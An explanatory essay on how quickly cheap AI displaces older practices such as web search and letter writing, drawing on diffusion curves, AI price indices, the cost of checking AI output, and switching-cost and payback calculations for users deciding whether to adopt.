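# Switching costs, habit and how fast cheap AI displaces older ways of doing things

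## What it means for a technology to displace a habit

In the study of technology, displacement is a fall in the use of an older practice because a newer one has taken over its job. Economists and sociologists usually study it through diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time, and can draw on a long record that includes seed corn, farm machinery, medicines and locomotives. Artificial intelligence is the newest case. Many people can now use a free chatbot to write, explain and look things up, and a common argument is that this low price will soon lead people and organisations to drop their older ways of doing whatever AI can do. The argument is hard to test without defining its terms and, above all, distinguishing the adoption of a new technology from the abandonment of an old practice.

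Suppose a woman uses a free chatbot on her phone to draft a complaint to her landlord. The next morning she wants a pharmacy's opening hours and types the question into a search engine, as she has done for fifteen years. She has adopted the chatbot, because adoption means starting to use a technology, whatever happens to the old one. But she still searches as much as before. Drafting the complaint didn't replace a search, because the search engine never drafted letters.

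Most chatbot users are in her position. The web-traffic firm Similarweb, whose figures appear in Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, found that 95% of ChatGPT users also visited Google in September 2025. The share was still 95% in May 2026, although visits to AI platforms had grown by 70% in a year. But the figure counts anyone who visited Google at all, including a person who now searches a tenth as often as before. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour more directly, using browser software that logged the page visits of 308 American Chrome users. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one. Most sessions included a search engine, and sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. About a third of the chatbot conversations asked for something new, such as a piece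 of writing, which search engines had not been providing. The sample is small, and most participants came through Facebook advertisements.

### Measures of use, from weak to strong

Five measures turn up in discussions of how far a technology has spread. The table puts them in order of strength.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used | The person has tried the new way | Whether she came back |
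| Used weekly | She keeps coming back | Whether for one task or fifty |
| Used daily | It is part of her routine | Which tasks, and whether the old way ever did them |
| Share of a task done the new way | How the work divides between new and old | Whether the old way shrank or the total grew |
| Old way dropped | The old practice has ended for that task | Whether the new technology was the cause |

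Mere availability ranks below all five. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* describes an experiment in which people had to find answers on British government web pages. Four-fifths of them saw a chatbot beside the text, but only 40% of those people sent it a message. The share was 53% when the chatbot had a whole page to itself, and 31% and 26% in the two versions that put it in a small box in the corner.

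A high figure on one measure is weak evidence about the next because the unit changes from people to occasions to tasks and finally to the old practice. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Their records contain 56,578 households that used ChatGPT and 291,747 that searched on Google, a ratio of about one to five. Measured by occasions, the ratio was about one to 150, with some 409,000 ChatGPT sessions against 61.7 million Google queries. The second ratio could not have been guessed from the first, though part of the gap arises because a session can hold several questions. The data also leave out phones.

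A new technology's growing share of a task doesn't by itself show that it is displacing the old way, because use of the old way may be growing too. In November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's, without explaining how it had compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A month earlier Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Google queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, as reported by Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Both claims can be true if people are asking more questions than they used to.

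People do not always meet these measures in order, either. Someone who hands her yearly tax return to an AI system has completely dropped the old way of doing that task, but she would not show up in a survey as a daily user.

To find displacement, a researcher has to look at the old practice and estimate what would have happened to it without the new technology. In one of two approaches, Shi and colleagues compared 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, for at least three weeks in a row, with households that would begin later. The new users had been making about 35 conventional searches a week. That number rose by about 9 in the first four weeks, but by weeks 20 to 30 it had fallen by about 14, or 39%. Over the same ten months, the share of all households that used Google in a given month stayed near 49%, so a measure of reach would not have shown the fall.

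But the households chose when to start using a chatbot. Someone hunting for a job may take one up and search more at the same time, then do less of both once the hunt is over. The other comparison avoids most of this problem. On 5 February 2025, a date no household had chosen, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Gemini, Google's chatbot. ChatGPT use rose, and conventional searching showed no detectable change overall. Conventional searching fell by 36% among households that made fewer than about 18 searches a week, with no detectable fall among heavier searchers. One possible reason is that light searchers more often want something an answer can supply, while heavy searchers are more often looking for a video or a discussion, but there is little evidence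 for this.

### When the old practice absorbs the new technology

Instead of competing with a new technology, the owner of an old practice can build it into that practice. Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results, and offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as "one seamless search experience".

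A woman looking for a pharmacy types the same words into the same search box as before. A language model may now write the answer, but she never decided to use one, and she may well say no if a survey asks whether she uses AI. Her habit (a response that a familiar situation triggers automatically) has survived the change in technology.

Whether this counts as displacement depends on the habit in question. Typing a question into Google has not declined, but a good AI summary could replace opening several websites to piece together an answer. The evidence for that is unclear. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more websites in search sessions where an AI Overview appeared, 17.2 on average against 12.1, but Google tends to show the summaries for the exploratory questions that send people to many sites anyway. The way people type questions may also change. According to Pichai's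 figures, as reported by Kanchwala, AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches.

### The diffusion curve

All of this describes a moment. For speed, the standard tool is a curve that the economist Zvi Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in the United States. Hybrid seed comes from crossing specially bred parent lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the older, open-pollinated kind. In most areas its share of the corn acreage rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again, in the shape of a stretched S. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described each area's S with a logistic function, which can be written as

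P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where P(t) is the share at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The slope b sets the speed. The last parameter, m, places the curve in time: it is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. Griliches used the date at which an area had planted 10% of its corn land with hybrids, which he called the origin, and which does the same work.

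The start date, speed and ceiling of adoption can vary separately. Iowa adopted hybrid corn early and quickly, while Alabama adopted it late and slowly. On the scale used in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a slope of 1.00 means hybrid seed's share took four years to go from 12% to 88%, and a slope of 0.5 means it took eight. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60%, because yields were so low and unreliable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Switching was a bad deal for the farmers who kept the old seed, so they were not late adopters.

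The ceiling is also the hardest parameter to estimate from early data. For example, two technologies might both have a slope of 0.5, but one will eventually do all of a task, with its midpoint at year 10, and the other only a fifth of it, with its midpoint at year 6.8. In year 0 each has a share of about 0.7%. In year 2 their shares are 1.8% and 1.7%, a difference no survey could detect. By year 10 the first has reached 50% and is growing at its fastest, while the second has reached 17% and is close to its ceiling.

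An adoption curve can track how many people use a technology or how much of an activity has moved to it. Almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who had adopted hybrids was well ahead of the share of land planted with them. Each acre planted with hybrid seed was an acre without the old seed, so the rise of one measured the fall of the other. Most activities don't work this way. Someone can use both a chatbot and a search engine in the same day, so a rise in chatbot use doesn't necessarily mean that search use has fallen.

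### Two explanations of the shape

Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, surveys the explanations and finds two in the lead. The more common is the epidemic model, which assumes that people hold back because they lack information and that they get it from those who already use the technology. New adoptions then depend on how many users there are to learn from and how many non-users are left to learn:

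dP/dt = b · P · (1 − P/K)

The technology spreads fastest halfway up the curve, because early on there are few people to learn from and near the end there are few left to teach. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve above.

The rival is the probit or threshold model, in which everyone may be fully informed but people differ in what they would gain and pay. Each person switches when the gain exceeds the cost. If the price falls by the same amount every year and the gains follow a bell curve, the few people who gain most switch first, then the many in the middle, and finally the few who gain little. The number of adopters then traces an S-curve even if no one learns from anyone else. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits the idea to a 1969 paper by the economist Paul David that remained unpublished for a long time.

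An S-shaped curve alone therefore cannot show why people are waiting, and what would speed up adoption depends on the reason. If people lack information, a price cut does little for those who have never seen the technology work. More publicity does nothing for people who are below their threshold, and in that case the spread stops when the price stops falling or the product stops improving. The corn data show signs of both causes of delay. Hybrids spread faster where the gain per farm was larger, as a threshold model would predict. But Griliches also noted that farmers doubted the new seed and needed time to be convinced, and that a large difference in yield takes less time to notice than a small one.

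### The claim in premises

The argument about AI can now be set out in steps.

1. AI is cheap, or soon will be.
2. AI is easy to take up, or soon will be.
3. People and organisations leave old ways of doing things when something cheaper and easier appears.
4. Therefore AI will displace habits across society quickly.

"Cheap" has to refer to the attention a task takes as well as its price. "Easy to take up" means that the switching cost, the one-off cost in money, time or effort of moving from one practice to another, is low. As throughout, "displace" means that the new practice causes the old one to decline.

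The remaining term to define is "quickly". A convenient measure is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which on the logistic curve is 4.4 divided by the slope. Five years would require a slope of about 0.9, close to the four-year pace on Griliches's scale, and ten years would require 0.44. At twenty-five years the slope is under 0.2, and much of the change could happen without anyone breaking a habit, as older people retire and younger ones never learn the old way. Five to ten years is the most useful definition, because most of the people who now have the habits would have to change them in that time.

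How quickly a technology displaces a habit also depends on when we start counting and how much of society we include. The breeding method behind commercial hybrid corn dates from 1918 at the latest. Good seed reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s, and parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land in hybrids by 1936. Parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. In 1959, hybrids covered close to 100% of corn land in most of the Corn Belt, while the South was still below its expected 70 or 80%. Local changes were fast but started at different times, so the national change was slow. The starting dates differed partly because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each locality separately. Something similar may hold for AI across tasks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but for any particular task the count starts only when AI can do it well enough to be worth using.

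## How cheap AI is, and what its price leaves out

The argument's first premise, that AI is cheap, can be true of one price and false of another. Suppose a property manager needs a two-page summary of a thirty-page lease. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The lease is about 16,000 tokens and the summary about 1,000. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which might add 4,000 tokens that the customer also pays for. According to *There's not enough AI*, by the investor Tunguz, from 30 July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At those prices, the summary costs 23 cents on Sol and about one cent on Luna.

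The $5 and $30 are posted prices per token. The 23 cents is a price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of capability, whichever model supplies it, such as this year's price for a summary as good as last year's best. The full cost of use is the fee plus the running effort, which here is the manager's time spent uploading the lease, checking the summary against it and correcting mistakes.

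Any of these can fall while another rises. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the price per task rises by 50%.

### How to measure the price of something that keeps improving

In January, a hypothetical market has two models, Basic at $1 per million tokens and Better at $4. In July, a third model, Newcomer, enters the market at $1 and is as capable as Better. The other two models' prices stay the same.

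A matched-model index tracks each model's price from month to month and averages the changes. Newcomer has no January price, so the index can't include it in the comparison. The other two models' prices haven't changed, so the index shows no fall.

A hedonic index uses every price on the list and estimates how much buyers pay for extra capability. In its simplest form it is a regression,

log p = a + β · q + d(t)

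where p is a model's price in month t, q is its capability, β is the premium for more capability, and d(t) is an effect common to all models on sale that month. The change in d from January to July is the change in price at constant capability. Fitted to the five prices in the example, the regression makes the better models about 2.7 times as expensive as Basic and puts the fall since January at 33%. Better is still on the list at $4 and counts as much as Newcomer, which holds the figure down. A researcher who tracked only the cheapest model at Better's level would report a fall of 75%.

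*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports both a matched-model and a hedonic price index for text and code models sold through programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software call the model directly. Zhu measured capability on a single scale fitted to 4,605 scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same months, so the whole fall in the hedonic index came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of that fall happened in February and September 2025, and the September drop was largely due to two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini.

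Zhu's central estimate is that the hedonic index rose 5% from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. The earlier fall came in jumps, so some flat stretches are to be expected, and seven months is too short to show whether the decline has paused or ended.

The 40% figure also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found that six of the benchmarks behaved differently for newer models than for older ones, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the models' ranking, but it cut the yearly fall to about 30%, because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. With all the benchmarks included, other ways of handling measurement error gave falls of up to 59%.

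Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a much steeper hedonic fall of 71% a year, after adjusting for speed and some other features as well as capability. From February 2024 to October 2026, they combined the makers' list prices, recorded by the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis, with sales figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They weighted each model by the tokens it sold. Their matched-model index fell by 14% a year when every model counted equally. When weighted by use, it rose by about 11% a year, because the makers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched them at promotional prices and raised the prices later.

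In both sets of data, a model already on sale seldom gets much cheaper, though there are exceptions, such as the 80% cut that Tunguz notes OpenAI made to Luna's price in July 2026. A firm that built its software around one model in 2025 would therefore usually have benefited little from falling prices unless it changed models, and how readily firms do that depends on their switching costs.

### The price of a test score

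Two other groups measured the cost of completing a task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Among the models that offered the best value when released, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

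The fastest fall in cost among recent estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. At the start of 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

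| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Token prices of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Token prices at constant capability, all models equal | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Token prices at constant capability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% |
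| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given test score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% (5 to 10 times) |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a given test score | Since 2023 | 92% (13 times) |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different models. Those in the last two rows leave out most of the models that offer poor value, as the 75% figure did in the example. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the yearly factor dropped by almost half. Weighting also matters. Zhu had usage figures for only 56 models, all for 2025. For those models, a hedonic index fell by 86% a year with equal weights and by 95% when weighted by use.

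The level of capability probably matters more. Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on their science benchmark, where the cost of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models, and found that the lowest token price for anything above the median capability of January 2025 had fallen by only 37% a year, which is close to the 1.7-fold figure and far below thirteenfold. So the steepest declines are mostly for work that AI has only recently learned to do, while the price of work it has done well for years is already low and is falling more slowly.

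Newer models tend to write more tokens per question, so the price per token falls faster than the price of an answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is well below an earlier one from Epoch AI, which tracked token prices and found that they fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but found no clear decline. Two of the three versions rose and one fell, and the uncertainty range for each included no change. This doesn't contradict the thirteenfold fall Epoch AI found, because Zhu's data were limited. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that had at some point been the cheapest way to reach a given score in Epoch AI's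 work. Epoch AI's tasks, however, are exam questions and puzzles with known answers, whereas a lease summary has no answer key and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough.

The low prices may also not last. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying part of their customers' bills. Open-weight models, which any company can download and sell, offer a partial check on this, because sellers of the same model compete and have little room for a markup. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of these models still fell about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, a decline they attribute to better algorithms. That part of the fall should last even if the subsidies end.

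### Who pays which price

Most of these figures describe prices that households never see. In an Epoch AI survey from March 2026, 38% of users relied on free tools, CoinGeek reported. Others pay a flat monthly subscription. Both groups can ask another question for free within their plan's limits, as they could before token prices fell. They benefit from the lower prices by getting a better model or a higher limit on the same plan.

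Firms that pay by use do see token prices, but they have taken much of the gain as better quality rather than lower prices. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by 17% a year, while the price of constant capability fell by 71%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) summarises a talk on an earlier analysis of OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which found that average prices paid were roughly flat. In a 2026 journal article from the same line of research, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe firms as trading up. In a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they report that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

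Spending per job can also rise while token prices fall if the model does more work, even when users don't trade up. Instead of summarising the lease in one pass, a model might read it several times, look up the relevant housing law, draft the summary and then check it. If that takes 500,000 tokens read and 40,000 written, the bill on Sol goes from 23 cents to $3.70. A 40% cut in token prices would bring it down to $2.22, still almost ten times the original cost. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect among the most capable models. The cost of running them on the study's benchmarks had risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

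It is less clear whether sellers also raised their prices in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company placed above its previous top line, Opus, cost $10 to $50 per million tokens in June, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. That is well above the price of Sol, but one expensive model isn't evidence of a general rise. In Zhu's data, the prices of models already on sale hardly moved between January and July. Neither Zhu's data nor those of Zhang and colleagues cover consumer subscriptions, and there is no good evidence that subscription prices rose generally.

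### How much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper

The usual measure of how demand responds to price is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from business use of models on OpenRouter and Azure, and its preliminary short-run figures are just above one. At exactly one, extra use offsets the lower price and total spending stays the same. At 1.1, halving the price multiplies use by 2.14 and raises spending by 7%.

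They take this to mean that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount consumed. If each token needed half the computing power and cost half as much, use would have to more than double for total computing power to rise. With an elasticity of 1.1, use would only slightly more than double.

An elasticity of one is not small for displacement, though, because it means that customers who pay by the token roughly double their use when the price halves. But they may be running more of the same jobs, or new ones, without giving up any older practice. A short-run figure also misses firms that take a year or two to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. And it can't be applied to households, who have always paid nothing for an extra question.

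Buyers seem to respond much more to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, other things equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about fifteen times the market share, while halving a model's price multiplies its share by only about 1.6. This probably understates the effect of price, since expensive models may have advantages that the benchmarks don't capture. Still, buyers accept large price gaps. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter.

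### The cost of checking

Part of the explanation may be that the fee is often a small part of what a task costs. Suppose the property manager's time costs her firm $40 an hour and she would need ninety minutes to write the lease summary herself, which comes to $60. With AI she spends five minutes uploading the lease and explaining what she wants, then twenty-five minutes checking the summary against the document. One time in twenty the draft is so poor that she has to write the summary herself after all. Her full cost of use is

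fee + w · (s + c) + r · H

where w is the cost of her time, s the time spent on setting up, c the time spent on checking and correcting, r the chance of having to start again and H the cost of doing the job by hand. On Sol that gives $0.23 + $20 + $3, or $23.23.

This is much cheaper than $60, but the fee makes up only 1% of it. If the fee fell thirteenfold, she would save 21 cents. If a better model let her check the summary in fifteen minutes instead of twenty-five, she would save $6.67, and her firm would still save money even if that model cost ten times as much as Sol.

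The minutes in this example are invented, and real measurements are scarce. The nearest evidence is on how much workers edit AI output. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, whom Ipsos (2026) drew from a nationally representative panel. The survey covered ten common work tasks, such as analysing data and reading documents. Workers said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, revised 27% more extensively, and largely redid 5%.

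Even the 66% took some effort. Only 6% of outputs went through unchanged, and most of the rest of that group needed a small correction that someone had to read the text to find. Editing is also a poor measure of checking, since a worker who checks every line and finds nothing wrong makes no more edits than one who forwards the text unread. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much workers edited and whether they reported saving time. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, although some of those workers may have been doing a more thorough job.

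Better models should need less checking, but a modest drop in the error rate may not save much time. If nineteen summaries in twenty are right, the manager still has to read all twenty, because she can't tell in advance which one is wrong. Even the best current models still need checking. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

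Some work needs so little checking that the model's fee can determine whether it is worth doing. Suppose a firm has a model sort 100,000 customer emails by subject, reading 500 tokens and writing 20 for each. The firm pays $310 on Sol or about $12 on Luna. Having an employee spend half a minute checking one email in every thousand adds $33. Moving from Sol to Luna therefore cuts the full cost from $343 to about $46, which might determine whether the firm sorts the emails at all. Jobs like this are probably common among the customers whose elasticity Demirer and colleagues measured, since much of the traffic on OpenRouter comes from software that works through many steps without a person reading each one.

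Falling token prices give someone looking up a pharmacy's opening hours no reason to switch from a search engine to a chatbot. Both are already free to use, and either takes a few seconds.

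## Switching costs and the decision to change

A new practice can be cheaper per use and still take effort to adopt. Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper wants AI to draft her letters to clients. Before it saves her any time, she has to learn what to ask for, give it her templates and find out what sort of mistakes it makes. This effort is a switching cost, which she incurs once, however many letters follow. The argument's second premise is that such costs are low.

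Economists developed the idea to study customers choosing between rival sellers. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, considered products that are identical until a customer buys one. After that they differ for her, because switching has a cost that staying does not. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that the cost arises when a customer has made an investment specific to her current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. They also use the term for the start-up cost of a first purchase, which is the kind the bookkeeper faces, since she has no AI supplier to leave.

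### What people pay when they switch

Learning is the most familiar switching cost. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of software, where someone who knows one package well works slowly in another until she learns it. Moving records is another switching cost. A landlord who changes accounting programs may have to export ten years of rent payments, rearrange the columns and check that nothing is missing, even if she already knows the new program.

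Contracts can create switching costs even when switching takes no work. A traveller who changes airlines has nothing to learn, but she gives up the free flight she had nearly earned on her frequent-flyer card. Although this loss matters to her as much as any other, Farrell and Klemperer distinguish it from "real" switching costs because it uses up no time or materials, and the airline keeps what she loses.

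Equipment ties people to the products that fit it. Klemperer notes that Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other manufacturers could not sell blades for them. IBM's computers were incompatible with one another until the System/360 family, so a customer could face a switching cost even when moving from one IBM computer to another.

Uncertainty about quality is less clearly a switching cost. A patient who trusts her dentist takes a risk by switching to a new one, even though the new one may be just as good. Farrell and Klemperer treat this uncertainty as closely related to switching costs but separate from them, because their models assume that customers already know how good every product is. Under the broader definition used here, the time spent finding out is a switching cost, and for AI it may be one of the larger ones. The bookkeeper can learn to operate a chatbot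 in an afternoon, but she may need to write letters with it for months to learn when she can trust it.

Some switching costs recur when a person switches back. Farrell and Klemperer call these "transactional" costs and distinguish them from learning costs. Someone who has learned two programs can switch between them at no further cost, whereas someone who returns rented equipment and rents from another supplier has to pay again to reverse the move.

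Running effort and a liking for the old way can also keep a person from changing, but neither is a switching cost. If the bookkeeper woke up one morning with the new tool installed, her templates loaded and the necessary skills already learned, all for free, she would have no switching costs left. If she then used the tool, a switching cost had been holding her back. If she went back to writing the letters herself because the drafts took too long to check, the obstacle was running effort, and if she went back because she enjoys writing to her clients, it was preference. A free training course would help only with the switching cost.

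Learning effort and running effort are hard to separate at the start. Someone new to AI checks everything, and with practice she learns which parts of a draft need a close look, so some of the checking she does in the first month is part of the effort of learning.

### When the change pays for itself

Let S be the switching cost and G the yearly gain, which is the value of the time saved minus the yearly price. If the bookkeeper expects to use the tool for T years and discounts future money at a rate r, she should change when

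G · [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / r > S

The left side adds up the yearly gains, giving less weight to later ones. A rougher guide is the payback time, S divided by G, which is how long she needs to earn back what she spent.

Suppose the tool saves her 20 minutes a week and she values her time at $30 an hour, or $520 a year. A subscription costs $240 a year, so she gains $280. Learning to use the tool takes 15 hours, or $450, which she recovers in 1.6 years. With a discount rate of 10%, two years of gains are worth $486 today, slightly more than the $450 she gives up to learn it. At 25% they are worth only $403, and she should keep writing her own letters unless she expects to use the tool for longer.

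If the tool were free, the payback time would fall to 0.87 years. If it still cost $240 a year but took half as long to learn, the payback time would be 0.80 years. The free tool is still the better deal if she keeps it for more than about eleven months, because it saves her $240 every year, while faster learning saves her 7.5 hours only once. Payback time measures how soon she breaks even, which may be what a hesitant person cares about, but it leaves out what she gains afterwards.

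The amount of use changes which obstacle matters. The table gives payback times for the same tool when it saves more or less time.

| Time saved per week | $240 a year, 15 hours to learn | Free, 15 hours to learn | $240 a year, 7.5 hours to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 22.5 years | 1.7 years | 11.3 years |
| 20 minutes | 1.6 years | 0.87 years | 0.80 years |
| 60 minutes | 4 months | 3.5 months | 2 months |

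For someone who would save ten minutes a week, the subscription costs nearly as much as the saved time is worth, so a price cut matters a great deal. The price matters little to someone who would save an hour a week, and a shorter learning period would help her more. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that the largest software developers that buy AI models can recover the cost of adopting a new one within weeks, while the smallest may never do so.

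Many people already have a free chatbot, which puts them in the middle column, where only a better tool can shorten the payback time.

### When it makes sense to wait

Even when a change would pay for itself now, waiting a year may bring a larger return. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that people may put off adopting a useful technology because they expect it to improve. Fast progress can therefore slow adoption for a while.

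Suppose the bookkeeper expects next year's version to take only 5 hours to learn instead of 15. Waiting would save her ten hours, worth $300, but she would give up this year's gain of $280. Ignoring discounting, she would be $20 better off. But she wouldn't benefit from waiting again next year, when the whole switching cost will be $150. Another year's delay could save her at most that amount and would cost her at least $280.

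Her decision should also depend on how much of what she learns now will still be useful later. If next year's tool takes 15 hours to learn from scratch and nothing carries over, starting now means spending $450 for a gain of $280 and then spending $450 again. She would do better to wait in that case, but has no reason to wait if everything carries over. The break-even point is a little under 40%. Above that, this year's gain exceeds the value of the learning she will have wasted. Skill with chatbots probably carries over well, since a user who has learned to describe a task clearly can do so with any of them. Knowing the particular mistakes of one model is less likely to stay useful.

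Uncertainty is another reason to delay, even when nobody expects improvement. The standard treatment is *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. If a person can't get her money back and can put off the decision, the chance to wait and learn more has a value, called an option value. She gives that up by changing now, so it can make sense to postpone a change even if it would be worth making on average.

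Suppose a more demanding tool takes 30 hours to learn, which is $900 of the bookkeeper's time. It costs $240 a year and will be useful for three years. It is equally likely to save her 40 minutes a week or nothing, and in a year her colleagues will tell her which. If she starts now and it works, she gains $800 a year for three years, after paying the subscription. If it doesn't, she cancels after one year and has lost $240. Averaging the two and subtracting the $900 leaves $180, so the change looks worthwhile. Waiting a year and starting only on good news is better, because it gives her an even chance of two years' gains minus the learning cost, which averages $350. The extra $170 comes from not spending 30 hours on a tool that turns out to be useless.

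Now suppose two hours with a free version would tell her whether the tool works for her. She spends $60 worth of time on the trial, goes on to the full 30 hours only if it succeeds, and comes out $690 ahead on average. Waiting no longer has any advantage, because she can find out quickly and reverse the decision with almost no loss. Most personal use of AI is more like this, since a user can cancel a monthly plan and still write her own letters, at least until she gets out of practice.

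A short trial can miss serious errors, though. If a tool gets one letter in twenty badly wrong, it has a 74% chance of getting through six test letters without a serious mistake. The bookkeeper would then trust it more than she should, and learn about the errors from her clients.

### How economists measure switching costs

Most switching costs aren't charged as fees, so researchers infer them from what people do. If customers stay put when a rival is $100 cheaper, leaving seems to cost them more than $100. Farrell and Klemperer survey several such estimates. Norwegian bank customers behaved as if moving a loan cost 4.12% of its value. American households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. In a study of television viewing, 72% of viewers acted as if switching channels had a cost.

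The last two results are hard to take literally. Nobody needs training to eat a different cereal, and changing the channel takes one press of a button. The estimates must also reflect something else, such as taste or habit.

People who stay with a product because they like it look the same as people who stay because leaving is a nuisance. Suppose two firms each offer their staff health plans A and B, and nobody ever changes plan. At one firm, half the staff prefer A and half prefer B. At the other, everyone would take the cheaper plan but dreads the paperwork. The two firms' records are identical until A's price rises and new people arrive. Recruits at the first firm then still divide between the plans much as existing staff do, while recruits at the second choose B and the existing staff in A stay there.

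Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, used this kind of comparison at a real firm that had made a major change to its health insurance. According to Econlib, three of the firm's plans covered the same services from the same doctors, so they differed only financially. The premium for the most comprehensive plan then rose, and Handel compared employees who joined that year with those who had joined the year before. Each group had about 1,500 people, and their demographics were almost identical. The newest employees had to choose a plan, and far fewer of them took the comprehensive one. Many of those who had joined a year earlier already had it and would keep it if they did nothing.

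Since the two groups were so alike, differences in taste can hardly explain the gap. Handel then fitted a model of insurance choice that allowed for people's health and dislike of risk. According to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the model's estimate of the average loss from inertia was $2,032 per employee per year.

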